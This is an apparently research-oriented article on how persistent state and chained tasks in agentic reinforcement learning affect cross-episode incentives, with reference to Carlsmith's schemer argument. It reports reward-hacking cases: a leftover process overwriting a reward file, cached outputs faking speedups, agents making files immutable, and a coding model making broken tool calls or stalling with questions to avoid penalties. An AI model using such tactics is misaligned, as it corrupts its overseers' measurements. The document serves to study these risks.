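# Persistent environment state and chained tasks in agentic reinforcement learning

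## Rollouts, rewards and where an episode ends

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers now apply it to language-model agents, which run commands, edit files and operate other software over many steps. These actions change the agent's environment. A developer can discard the changes after each attempt and start the next one from a clean copy, but sometimes part of the environment survives, such as a repository, a file system, an account, a queue of tasks or a store of notes. The part that survives is called persistent environment state. A developer may also deliberately chain tasks, so that the output of one is the starting point of the next.

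What an agent does in one attempt can change how well a later attempt scores. The details of the update determine whether training rewards the agent for that later effect, and an argument in AI safety depends on the answer. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a model might perform well in training as a means of gaining power afterwards, and calls a model that does so a schemer. By definition, a schemer has goals that extend past the end of the training episode. Judging how likely training is to produce such goals therefore requires knowing where the episode ends, which is less obvious when an agent's work persists after the attempt.

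### A coding agent and its tests

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for training agents that fix bugs in software repositories. Each task has a written problem statement, a repository in some starting state, and a verifier, which is a program that runs tests. A harness, which is software such as Claude Code, connects the model to the repository. At each turn, the harness builds a context, the text that the model reads. The model writes a response, the harness executes any commands in it, and the repository moves to a new state. After the last turn, the verifier runs on the final state and returns 1 or 0, which is the only reward in the episode.

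A rollout is one such attempt, from starting state to end. The policy is the model being trained. Given a context, it assigns probabilities to what it could write next. In each round of training, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the verifier scores them, and an update adjusts the policy's weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch.

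The verifier grades only the final state of the repository, so the tests would still pass if an earlier attempt had already written half the fix. This does no harm as long as every rollout starts from the same files, which the framework of Du and colleagues ensures by running each trial in a fresh, isolated sandbox. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the overhead of this approach and lists the steps each rollout requires: provisioning a software environment, preparing it, letting the agent interact with it and resetting it.

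Earlier reinforcement learning on language models did not need a reset. In the standard version, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the completion does not determine the next prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single-step decision problem and contrasts it with agents whose actions alter an environment that then shapes what they face next. A coding agent, for example, changes files, while a chatbot's answer to a training prompt changes nothing outside the conversation.

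### How an action gets its credit

The simplest form of the update is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Written for a single rollout, with symbols that follow Lambert, it changes the model's weights θ by this amount:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here α is the learning rate, which scales the whole step, and s and a are the state and action at step t. Averaged over many rollouts, the sum after α gives the gradient, the direction in which the policy's average reward rises fastest. The term with the logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. The bracket in front of it, G minus b, is a number that sets how far to move and whether to move toward the action or away from it. The update therefore raises or lowers the probability of each action in the rollouts in proportion to how much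 better or worse things went afterwards than expected.

G is the return, the total reward credited to the action:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after an action adds about 0.35 to that action's return. With γ at 1 it adds the full 1, and with γ at 0 it adds nothing, because only the immediate reward counts. Zhang and colleagues write the objective for agents with a discount strictly between 0 and 1, but Lambert reports that training on human feedback usually sets it to 1. The coding setup has no discount either. One reward arrives at the end, and everything the policy wrote during the rollout receives the same credit for it. A pointless directory listing in a successful rollout is therefore reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug.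 Training distinguishes the two only over many rollouts, including some that contain the listing but not the fix.

Ending an episode removes later rewards from the return, while discounting only shrinks them. Lambert's sample code works backward from the last token, keeping a running total of reward, and at each token marked as terminal it multiplies the total from later tokens by zero. When γ is 1, these marks alone determine which rewards count toward which actions. If a developer put two tasks into one sequence without a terminal mark between them, the code would credit actions in the first task with the second task's reward, even though the agent and the repository had not changed.

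The derivation of the gradient contains another boundary, which is easier to miss. The probability of a rollout, written τ, is a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factor d₀ is the probability of the starting state, π that of each action, and p that of the environment's reaction to it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to the weights θ then removes the terms that don't depend on them, which are those for the starting state and the environment's reactions. Lambert explains that the starting-state term drops out because its distribution doesn't depend on θ. This is true for a fresh sandbox, but not for a repository that earlier rollouts of the same policy have edited.

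That leaves b, the baseline, which is the reward level to compare an outcome with. Subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. The difference G minus b is the advantage. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second model. It samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

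$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the coding agent attempts one bug eight times and the tests pass twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, and as Du and colleagues point out, such a group contributes no gradient. The advantage measures how a rollout did relative to the others in its group, so it is informative about the agent's choices only when all eight started from the same state. If one had started with a half-repaired repository, its high score would partly reflect luck.

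### Weights, context and environment

The effects of one rollout can carry over to another through the model's weights, its context or the environment. Calling all three "memory" makes them easy to confuse.

Each update changes the weights by design. If a rollout goes well and the update makes its actions more probable, later rollouts will differ as a result. This learning works the same way whether or not each rollout starts in a fresh sandbox.

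The context holds what the model has read and written so far in the current rollout, though a harness may compact or rewrite this history between turns. In the basic setup, the context begins with the problem statement and disappears when the rollout ends.

The environment is everything else that the agent can change, such as the repository, installed packages, a database, or an account on some service. Persistent environment state concerns only the environment. Carryover is state written during one rollout that a later rollout can read or that affects it in some other way. If an agent saves notes to a file and the harness pastes the file into the next rollout's prompt, the notes reach the model through its context, but they still count as carryover because they were stored in the environment between rollouts. This is consistent with Du and colleagues, who formally treat the harness itself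 as part of the environment.

We single out the environment because the policy can act on it directly. In an ordinary training setup, an agent can't edit its own weights during a rollout, and its context doesn't outlast the task, but it can leave a file behind in the environment.

### Two things that "episode" can mean

Most training code treats the rollout as the episode, and most people would too. Carlsmith calls a unit of this kind the *intuitive episode*, meaning a natural-seeming stretch of activity that developers reward at the end and have decided to call an episode. Examples include a game of chess and a chatbot's exchange with a user. The term describes a choice that developers make and doesn't by itself determine what training does.

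The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. What fixes its length is the updates themselves. If a consequence of an action can happen, and an update can then come out differently because of it, the consequence lies inside. Carlsmith gives the outer limit with an example. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update ever responded to anything that happened later. It may be far shorter. (One commenter on the Alignment Forum, where he also posted this part of the work, thinks the concept confused.)

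He excludes two things from the incentivized episode. First, suppose a supervisor predicts an action's results a year ahead and rewards the model today based on that prediction. The year doesn't count, because the update responds to the prediction and not to the results. Second, the incentivized episode doesn't get longer just because training happens to produce a model with longer-term goals. A model rewarded for gold coins collected within ten minutes might end up wanting gold coins for all time, and might score just as well as one that wants them only for the ten minutes. The incentivized episode is still ten minutes long, because no update would have penalized the model for ignoring what happens after that.

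Carlsmith argues that the two kinds of episode don't necessarily coincide, though he sees why people tend to assume they do. Developers may give the reward at the end of the unit, the environment may reset between units, or there may be no obvious way for actions in one unit to affect another, but none of these guarantees that the two coincide. His counterexample comes from ordinary language-model training, where someone might call the prediction of a single token an episode. As he understands transformers, training still pushes the model to prepare for later tokens, because computation at one position can also help with the predictions that follow.

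His more useful example for carryover is a dilemma in which an agent can, each day, take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The developer treats each day as an episode, but if training pushes the agent toward giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. A coding agent faces the same choice when its working directory persists between rollouts. It could use some of its limited turns to write a script that sets up the test suite in seconds. The script would come too late to help with the current bug, and losing those turns might keep the agent from fixing it, but the agent in the next rollout could use the script.

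Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls "too-hazy", is that plain policy gradients learn to take the 1 unit of reward, and that training may well stay within the chosen episode by default. This can hold even if the agent is able to trade reward now for more reward later. But he also lists training methods that give the opposite result, and he calls for experiments and a close look at the details of each training process.

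### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for the gap between what would improve performance and what training teaches. An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

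Their example is a system that recommends news and scores points for predicting what users will click. Some users are harder to predict than others, so the system has an incentive to raise its score by driving away the less predictable ones. A myopic algorithm leaves this incentive hidden because its updates never reflect how a recommendation affects who comes back. Adding a selection process that compares whole learners over longer periods may reveal the incentive. Even then, the system might not pursue it, because working out which recommendations drive people away is hard.

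The incentive to leave a script in a shared directory for the next rollout is hidden if no update makes the agent more likely to leave one because it helps that rollout. The term "hidden" is slightly misleading, because a capable coding agent may understand perfectly well that the script would help. Krueger and colleagues note that removing or hiding an incentive is different from prohibiting the behavior, which may still occur incidentally. For example, an agent may leave scripts behind because its pretraining data contain many engineers who do. Conversely, an agent that never leaves a script may have had too little training to discover that doing so helps, so its behavior doesn't show that the incentive is hidden.

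When a shared directory, account or task queue outlives a rollout, and something in it can raise a later score, there is a cross-episode incentive, because giving up reward now can bring more reward later. The developer's definition of an episode and the terminal mark in the code stay the same. But the environment no longer enforces the separation that made the intuitive episode look like the incentivized one, and a rollout's starting state now depends on the policy that the update is changing. Does the incentivized episode then grow to include later rollouts, or does the incentive stay hidden?

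## How state passes from one rollout to the next

An action in one rollout can affect a later rollout only if something it left behind still exists when the later one runs. Before looking at what the update rewards, it helps to know what survives, which rollout encounters it and when it is deleted. These details differ considerably between a file system, a customer database, a queue of training tasks and a store of notes.

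### Repositories and file systems

A coding agent leaves behind its edits to the source files and any installed packages, build outputs and scratch scripts. Any later rollout that opens the same directory can read all of this, whether it is fixing a new bug or retrying the old one. Deleting the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, erases everything inside it.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how passing state between rollouts can go wrong. In this benchmark, agents fix a series of related bugs in one repository. The developers' fix for one bug in the amaranth project touched four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated backend files. A later bug report concerned two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, the later rollout gets the same task as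 a predecessor that submitted its work as complete without solving it. The benchmark pairs each such start with a clean start by the same agent, so the difference in score shows the effect of the leftover state.

Files can also outlast the model's context without passing to another rollout. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes training on bug-fixing tasks that span several context windows. The repository and workspace stay as they were when new messages replace old ones, and the agent can reuse what it found earlier. Each task is still a single rollout because it has one starting state and one submission. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes an episode from a session, which is a continuous stretch of interaction with an agent. One episode can span several sessions if the state persists between them.

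### Accounts and databases

A customer-service agent changes records rather than files. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of how developers build training environments, gives the example of a customer who wants to return an item. The agent looks up the order and issues a refund through a tool, and the verifier compares the final state of a SQL database with the expected one.

If the database persisted into a second attempt at the same return, the refund would already be there. The agent could do nothing and might still pass the comparison, or it could follow its instructions, issue a second refund and fail.

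A developer erases this kind of state by reloading the rows the task started with. Deleting the agent's container isn't always enough, because the database may run somewhere else. On a live service, there may be nothing to reload. If an agent sends an email from a real account, the developer can't unsend it, and it will still be in the sent folder when the next rollout uses that account.

### Task queues

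In some training runs, the policy's results determine which tasks come next. *FrogNano* (2026) describes training a small coding agent with a task generator that tests candidate tasks using rollouts of the current policy. It keeps tasks in a target range of difficulty for the next batch, because the policy learns little or nothing from tasks it always or never solves. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cruder rule for training a coding model. Cursor samples harder tasks more often later in training, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and thinking tokens in the rollouts.

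Here a rollout passes on only its result. The generator uses that result to give later rollouts different tasks, and the effect fades as newer results come in. *FrogNano* builds its tasks on snapshots of real repositories, so this can happen without any rollout seeing another's files. It can still affect incentives because, all else equal, a policy that fails more often will later get tasks that are easier to score on.

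### Memory and skill stores

Notes are the only kind of state that developers usually want to carry over between rollouts. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a policy alongside a library of skills, which are short written instructions. The library starts empty, and a separate model writes skills for it based on failed rollouts from the tasks with the lowest success rates. Later rollouts receive the relevant skills in their prompts.

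To test whether a skill helps, the system flips a coin for each skill in each rollout and compares the rollouts that got the skill with those that did not. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight receive a skill and three of them succeed, while only one of the other four does. The difference in success rate is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The system averages these differences over many groups, giving older ones less weight because the policy keeps changing. Once it has enough evidence about a skill, it permanently deletes the skill if even the upper end of its estimated effect is below zero. It retires a skill that no longer helps if the policy reliably succeeds without it, but can restore the skill after later failures.

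So the policy's work does reach its later rollouts, but indirectly: the policy supplies the failures, and another model supplies the words.

*From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and updates only its stored memory and skills. The system saves a record of the steps after each episode. When similar steps appear in enough separate episodes, it writes a general procedure, and a procedure that seems to help can become a skill that the agent calls directly. Each skill has a reliability score of (successes + 1) / (uses + 2), so a skill that worked in seven of eight uses scores 0.8. Skills with low scores stay on probation or are archived. Later episodes inherit a lot from earlier ones, but no gradient update rewards the earlier episodes for what they passed on. A developer could also train a model to write better notes by rewarding it for what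 later rollouts achieve with them, which amounts to rewarding a chain of tasks as a whole.

### A fresh sandbox for every rollout

The standard practice is to give each rollout its own sandbox so that no state carries over. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning on agents. Cursor gives every environment a dedicated virtual machine, keeps hundreds of thousands of them in a cluster, and can start more than 500 a second in each cluster. Smaller projects also do this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a training set of about 280 bug-fixing tasks, each in its own container with no network access.

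Creating and resetting these environments slows training. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed the training of a model with 8 billion parameters on bug-fixing tasks. A step without failures took 366 seconds on average, of which text generation took 54% and the weight update 23%. Environment resets, which in their setup meant downloading and launching a container image, took another 15%, or a little under a minute. When some environments timed out, the average step took 513 seconds, and resets took 78% of the rollout time. Such failures occurred about once in ten iterations in their production runs.

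*NitroBox* is a sandbox system designed to reduce this overhead. Its developers report that it creates sandboxes 10.6 times faster than Docker, the usual container software, and resets them 24.6 times faster. Replacing Docker with NitroBox cut one training run from 40.6 hours to 28.4, with the same task pass rate.

A 30% saving is a strong reason to avoid repeated setup. The crudest way to do that is to reuse a container and clean it less thoroughly, but this can carry state from one rollout into the next. *NitroBox* doesn't require this tradeoff because it uses copy-on-write. Many sandboxes share one set of original files, and the system makes a private copy of only what a sandbox changes. Each sandbox can then read the shared files quickly without its changes affecting the others.

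Cursor's platform can also snapshot an environment's files and memory and fork copies from the snapshot. Cursor uses snapshots to resume interrupted rollouts and to save an environment's final state for later inspection. A developer could also use a snapshot to start the next rollout from that final state, as a chain of tasks requires.

### What gets through anyway

Isolation can fail in ways that don't involve the agent's files, such as through processes left running. Before releasing *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long software projects, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own verifiers. In one attack, a background process started by the submission kept running and overwrote the reward file with a 1, so the step passed. The verifier now terminates the agent's processes before it computes the reward, and passes the score through a channel that the agent can't write to. Another attack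 used cached outputs to make an encryption function look 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. In both attacks, something left over from the agent's work affected its own grading. If a sandbox were reused for another rollout, similar leftovers could affect that rollout too.

Tan and colleagues found a milder case in the tests of Jekyll, a program that generates websites. Because of a bug, one test could not load a plugin it needed, so it passed only when an earlier test had already loaded the plugin into memory. The test framework runs tests in random order, so this test failed about a third of the time, which at first looked like a difference between two kinds of sandbox. A coding agent graded by that test would get a reward that partly depended on which tests had run before it.

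In the logs behind *What Broke & Why*, agents tried to make files immutable. An in-place cleanup script without the right permissions would fail to remove such a file, but deleting the whole container would remove it.

State could also pass between rollouts through services outside the sandbox, because resetting a virtual machine does not reset a service running on another machine. Cursor, for example, runs some tools, such as semantic search over a codebase, outside the environment, and keeps a separate copy of its production backend for training. Cursor reports no leak through these services. Rollouts can also affect each other without sharing data. Gao and colleagues isolate their containers partly because many environments writing to disk at once would otherwise exhaust a shared quota and cause cascading failures.

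### Chains from a reference solution and chains from the agent's own output

A chained curriculum is an ordered series of tasks in which each builds on the one before. Somebody has to decide what the repository looks like when task *k* + 1 begins. Write $s_0^{(k+1)}$ for that starting state and $s_T^{(k)}$ for the state in which the agent left task *k*. There are two ways to fill it in:

$$\text{reference start: } s_0^{(k+1)} = S_k^{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad \text{own output: } s_0^{(k+1)} = s_T^{(k)}$$

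With a reference start, the developer discards the agent's code and installs a known correct solution, $S_k^{\text{ref}}$, before the next task. The tasks still run in order, but the policy's code doesn't carry over between them. With an own-output start, the next task begins from the code the policy wrote. For the policy gradient, this means the starting state depends on the weights θ, which it doesn't with a reference start.

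Jin and colleagues tested seven models on 100 chains containing 304 bugs in total, starting each bug either from the developers' earlier fixes or from the model's own earlier patches. The models resolved 58.9% of the bugs when starting from the developers' fixes, and 36.5% when starting from their own patches with a fresh conversation for each bug. Keeping the conversation as well raised this only to 36.9%, so the drop came mostly from the state of the repository rather than from the models forgetting what they had done. The gap probably overstates the effect for ordinary work, because the benchmark keeps only chains in which one model had already solved more than half the bugs when starting from the developers' fixes. But every combination of model and setup did worse when starting from its own code.

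*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which also runs each later task from both the developers' history and the agent's. Most of the added difficulty came from test failures that the agent had caused earlier and almost never fixed. Agent code that passed the earlier tests did not make later tasks detectably harder, which somewhat weakens the idea that agents leave subtler problems in the code.

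*SWE-Milestone* (2026) compares continuous work on a project with independent attempts at each milestone. On one repository, Gemini 3 Flash's independent attempts beat every continuous run, including those of stronger models.

Zeng and colleagues built 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and every step starts from exactly the workspace the agent left after the previous one. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of this gap must come from certain projects being harder throughout, and the researchers plan to add reference starts to separate this effect from that of the inherited workspace. They list four more benchmarks that carry the agent's own workspace forward: SlopCodeBench, SWE-Chain, EvoCode-Bench and SWE-STEPS.

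The software chains in *EvoArena* (2026) use reference starts, since the benchmark applies the developers' update after each milestone. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) orders each repository's issues into a sequence but gives every task its own base commit, the version of the code where work starts. The agent is meant to accumulate knowledge, not code. *Learning to Commit* (2026) has an agent attempt old changes to a repository, then shows it what the developers did. The agent summarizes the difference in a skill document that it carries forward, while the code comes from the project's history.

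All the benchmarks in this group are for evaluation. Chains that build on the agent's own output are awkward for training because each step must wait for the previous one to end, and a whole task in Multi-step SWE has a time budget of 10 to 60 hours.

*CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains on inherited repositories. Each training example contains the repository as an earlier task left it, the record of that earlier session, and the next task. The policy attempts the next task several times. Some rollouts get a note about the earlier session, some get none, and one gets a note written for a different repository. A policy that follows notes blindly will do badly on that last rollout. On Jin and colleagues' chains, the trained model with its notes resolved 25.7% of bugs, against 21.0% for the untrained model without notes, and needed 17% fewer steps.

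However, a frozen copy of the original model writes the notes, so the policy learns to use them but its training can't change them. Training also revisits the same boundaries, and no later rollout appears to start from the policy's own edits. The experiments do show that useful notes identify where to look in the repository and which tests to run. Leaving out the earlier session's reasoning didn't make the next task take more steps.

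### Training on live user sessions

When the training data come from real users, the repository belongs to the user, so there is no container to delete. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains on such data. Cursor serves the current model to its users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks for regressions and deploys the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can deploy several new versions in a day.

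In a comparison of model versions, the persistence rate of the agent's edits in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Persistent edits are good for Cursor, but they also carry state into later rollouts. When the user returns the next morning, a newer version of the model will open a project that contains code from an older one.

Cursor's users are also part of the state. Someone who has a bad session may give the agent smaller tasks next time or stop using it, much like the readers in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender example.

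Jackson and colleagues describe two ways the model gamed its reward. Cursor used to discard examples with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Both tricks improved the reward for the interaction in which they occurred. Cursor doesn't report any behavior that sacrificed one session to benefit a later one, but it doesn't report looking for any either. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often, so a single reward would cover consequences over a longer period.

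RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop, in which a reinforcement learning framework computes an immediate reward from whether the user accepts or rejects the agent's output. Accepted code stays in the project long after that reward has been used in an update.

### Sharing in sequence and sharing at the same time

When rollouts share state in sequence, earlier rollouts can affect later ones, but not the reverse. For example, an agent may leave a script that a later agent finds. The weights have often been updated in between, so the later agent has a slightly different policy from the one that wrote the script. Live sessions on one project usually work this way, as do skill libraries that change between training steps.

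Rollouts in the same batch run at the same time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports training with 16 software tasks per batch and 64 attempts at each, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. Separate containers keep the 64 attempts at a task from affecting each other. If they shared one directory, each attempt would be exposed to the others' half-finished edits, and any of them could help or damage the others while they ran.

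Helping another rollout pass also lowers the helper's own advantage if the 64 attempts form the group whose average serves as the baseline. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two passes, suppose one of the failing rollouts leaves a script that lets another one pass. The mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and the helper's advantage drops from −0.58 to about −0.77. Helping a later batch doesn't have this effect, since the later rollouts belong to a different group.

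The two kinds of sharing aren't always clearly distinct. Cursor can replace the weights during a rollout, and Gao and colleagues run rollouts and training in parallel, so several versions of a policy may be in use at once.

In the table below, a policy's "own work" means files, records or notes that the policy, or an earlier version of it, produced.

| Case | What a later rollout starts with | Used for | Does it inherit the policy's own work? |
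|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sandbox per rollout (Cursor, Tan and colleagues) | A clean copy | Training | No, unless a process, cache or shared service leaks |
| Tasks chosen by earlier results (*FrogNano*) | A snapshot of a real repository and a task of suitable difficulty | Training | Only as a success rate |
| Skill library (Zhu and colleagues) | Skills that another model wrote from the policy's failures | Training | Indirectly |
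| Memory store (Tang and colleagues) | Records, procedures and skills from earlier episodes | Running a fixed model | Yes, with no weight update |
| Reference-start chains (*EvoArena*, *SWE-Bench-CL*) | The developers' code | Evaluation | No code, though the agent may keep notes |
| Historical commits with a skill document (*Learning to Commit*) | The developers' code and the agent's document | Improving the document | The document only |
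| Own-output chains (Zeng and colleagues) | The agent's own workspace | Evaluation | Yes |
| Both kinds of start (Jin and colleagues, SWE-Maintain, *SWE-Milestone*) | The developers' code or the agent's own | Evaluation | Only in the own-output runs |
| Repeat of a failed task (*SWE-Residual*) | A predecessor's unsuccessful attempt | Evaluation | Only if the predecessor was the same model |
| Saved task boundaries (Li and colleagues) | A repository from an earlier task, with notes from a frozen model | Training | Apparently not |
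| Live user sessions (Jackson and colleagues) | The user's project, including edits the user kept | Training | Yes, often from an earlier version |

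## When each rollout is rewarded only for its own result

Suppose a coding agent's working directory survives from one rollout to the next, and the update credits each rollout only with its own test result. Training will not teach the agent to improve the directory for the next rollout. On average, the update discourages any such effort that lowers the current rollout's reward, however much it raises the next one's, even though the same policy acts in both rollouts. The proof depends on details of the update, and a common choice of baseline can invalidate it.

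### What the update leaves out

Number the rollouts from 1 to N in the order they run. Rollout k starts in the state that rollout k − 1 left behind and ends with a reward $R_k$. Its *score*, a term from statistics that has nothing to do with test results, is the sum of the log-probability gradients from the REINFORCE formula:

$$z_k = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(k)} \mid s_t^{(k)}\big)$$

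The score averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. A change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely, and the two effects cancel when each action is weighted by its probability. This holds from any starting state, whatever earlier rollouts did.

The log-probability of the whole sequence is the sum over its rollouts, so the gradient of the total reward pairs every reward with every score:

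$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j R_j\Big] = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{E}[R_j z_k]$$

If j is smaller than k, the reward $R_j$ already exists when rollout k begins. Nothing in rollout k can change it, so the score averages to zero against it and the term vanishes. If j is larger than k, the term need not vanish, because what the policy did in rollout k can change a later reward. That leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j R_j\Big] = \underbrace{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[R_k z_k]}_{\text{each rollout's own result}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \sum_{j>k} \mathbb{E}[R_j z_k]}_{\text{effects on later rollouts}}$$

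An update that credits each rollout with its own reward computes $\sum_k (R_k - b_k)\,z_k$, where $b_k$ is the baseline. The baseline averages out, and only the terms for each rollout's own result remain. In a sequence of eight rollouts, the update keeps eight terms and drops 28 cross-terms. What it keeps has a simple meaning. Write $V_\theta(s)$ for the expected reward of a rollout that starts in state s, and $d_k$ for the distribution of rollout k's starting states. Then

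$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (R_k - b_k)\,z_k\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_k}\big[\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s)\big]$$

This is the gradient of each rollout's reward with its starting state held fixed. The update omits the cross-terms, which capture how a change in the policy would change the starting states. These terms are all zero when every rollout gets a fresh sandbox, but with a persistent directory they can be larger than the terms the update keeps.

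A similar omission occurs within single episodes. Many practical algorithms estimate discounted values but don't discount the weight they give to later states. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) points out that the resulting update accounts for how the policy changes the value of states but not for how it changes which states occur. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly finds that, in episodic tasks, what these algorithms compute is proportional to the gradient of long-run performance only if changing the policy doesn't change the distribution of states. Both papers treat the omission as a defect, but it is useful to someone who wants a policy to ignore later rollouts, because it keeps the cross-episode incentive hidden.

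### The helper script

With the numbers from Carlsmith's dilemma, writing a helper script and leaving it in the directory costs a rollout 1 point, and the next rollout gains 10. Let $L_k$ be 1 if rollout k leaves a script and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, the reward is

$$R_k = 10\,L_{k-1} - L_k$$

Let p be the probability that the policy leaves a script. With the starting state held fixed, whether a rollout gets the 10 points is already settled, so raising p changes its expected reward at a rate of −1. The cross-term, which captures the effect on the next rollout, adds +10, so the gradient of the total is +9 for every rollout that has a successor. Rewarding each rollout only for its own result therefore pushes p down, even though raising p would increase the total reward.

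At p = 0.5, the average reward is 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If every rollout left a script, each one after the first would get 9. Training instead moves p toward 0, and the average reward falls toward 0 with it. The training curve declines even though each update, on average, improves the choices a rollout makes given its starting state. Krueger and colleagues ran a small version of this dilemma, in which REINFORCE with a discount of zero learned to defect.

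The probability p of leaving a script falls more slowly as it approaches zero. If a single weight sets the log-odds of leaving a script, the expected update to that weight is proportional to −p(1 − p), which shrinks with p near zero. At a constant learning rate, p takes about seven times as long to fall from 10% to 1% as from 50% to 10%. A policy can therefore keep leaving scripts occasionally for a long time, even though training steadily discourages it.

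### Does a lucky start reinforce the policy behind it?

Carlsmith compares updates like this one to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects and ignores what the act is evidence of. The update favors better actions within an episode but doesn't favor policies that lead to good episodes. In a footnote, he questions this. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the previous day's agent cooperated and thinks both possibilities equally likely. It expects 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting. In a good episode, it gets far more than it expected, and the update is proportional to the difference. Policies that tend to end up in good episodes might then receive more reinforcement, "at least initially", though he leaves the question open.

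The numbers for the helper script are the same, shifted by a constant. With p = 0.5 and a baseline of 4.5, there are four equally likely cases. The score is +0.5 for a rollout that leaves a script and −0.5 for one that doesn't.

| Inherits a script | Leaves a script | Reward | Advantage | Score | Push toward leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +2.25 |
| Yes | No | 10 | +5.5 | −0.5 | −2.75 |
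| No | Yes | −1 | −5.5 | +0.5 | −2.75 |
| No | No | 0 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +2.25 |

Carlsmith is right that a lucky start reinforces whatever the agent does next. A rollout that inherits a script and leaves one pushes the policy toward leaving scripts by 2.25. But a rollout that inherits a script and leaves none is equally common and pushes the other way by 2.75. The average of the four cases is −0.25, which is −p(1 − p) times the 1 point lost by leaving a script, and the 10 points gained by inheriting one cancel out.

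The windfall does not matter more in a policy that already leaves scripts most of the time, even though most of that policy's good episodes include leaving one. At p = 0.9, 81% of rollouts inherit a script and leave one, but each pushes toward leaving by only 0.09, because an action that was already likely has a small score. The 9% that inherit a script and leave none push the other way by 1.71 each. Adding all four cases, weighted by how often they occur, gives −0.09, which is again p(1 − p) times −1.

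A rollout's windfall is the part of its reward that it would have received whatever it did. Given what the policy sees, its action is sampled independently of the windfall, so the windfall times the score (the gradient of the action's log-probability) averages to the product of their averages. The average score is zero, so the windfall adds nothing to the expected gradient. This remains true when the agent can see the inherited script. The policy may then behave differently depending on whether it finds one, but the score averages to zero in each case. An agent that finds a script chooses between rewards of 9 and 10, and an agent that finds none chooses between −1 and 0, so leaving nothing is better by 1 in both cases.

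An inherited script is in this respect like a reward that arrived before the rollout's first action. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) describes the standard practice within an episode of leaving rewards that came before an action out of that action's return, which reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. The own-reward update instead leaves out rewards that come after an action, once they fall past the rollout's boundary, and this changes the average.

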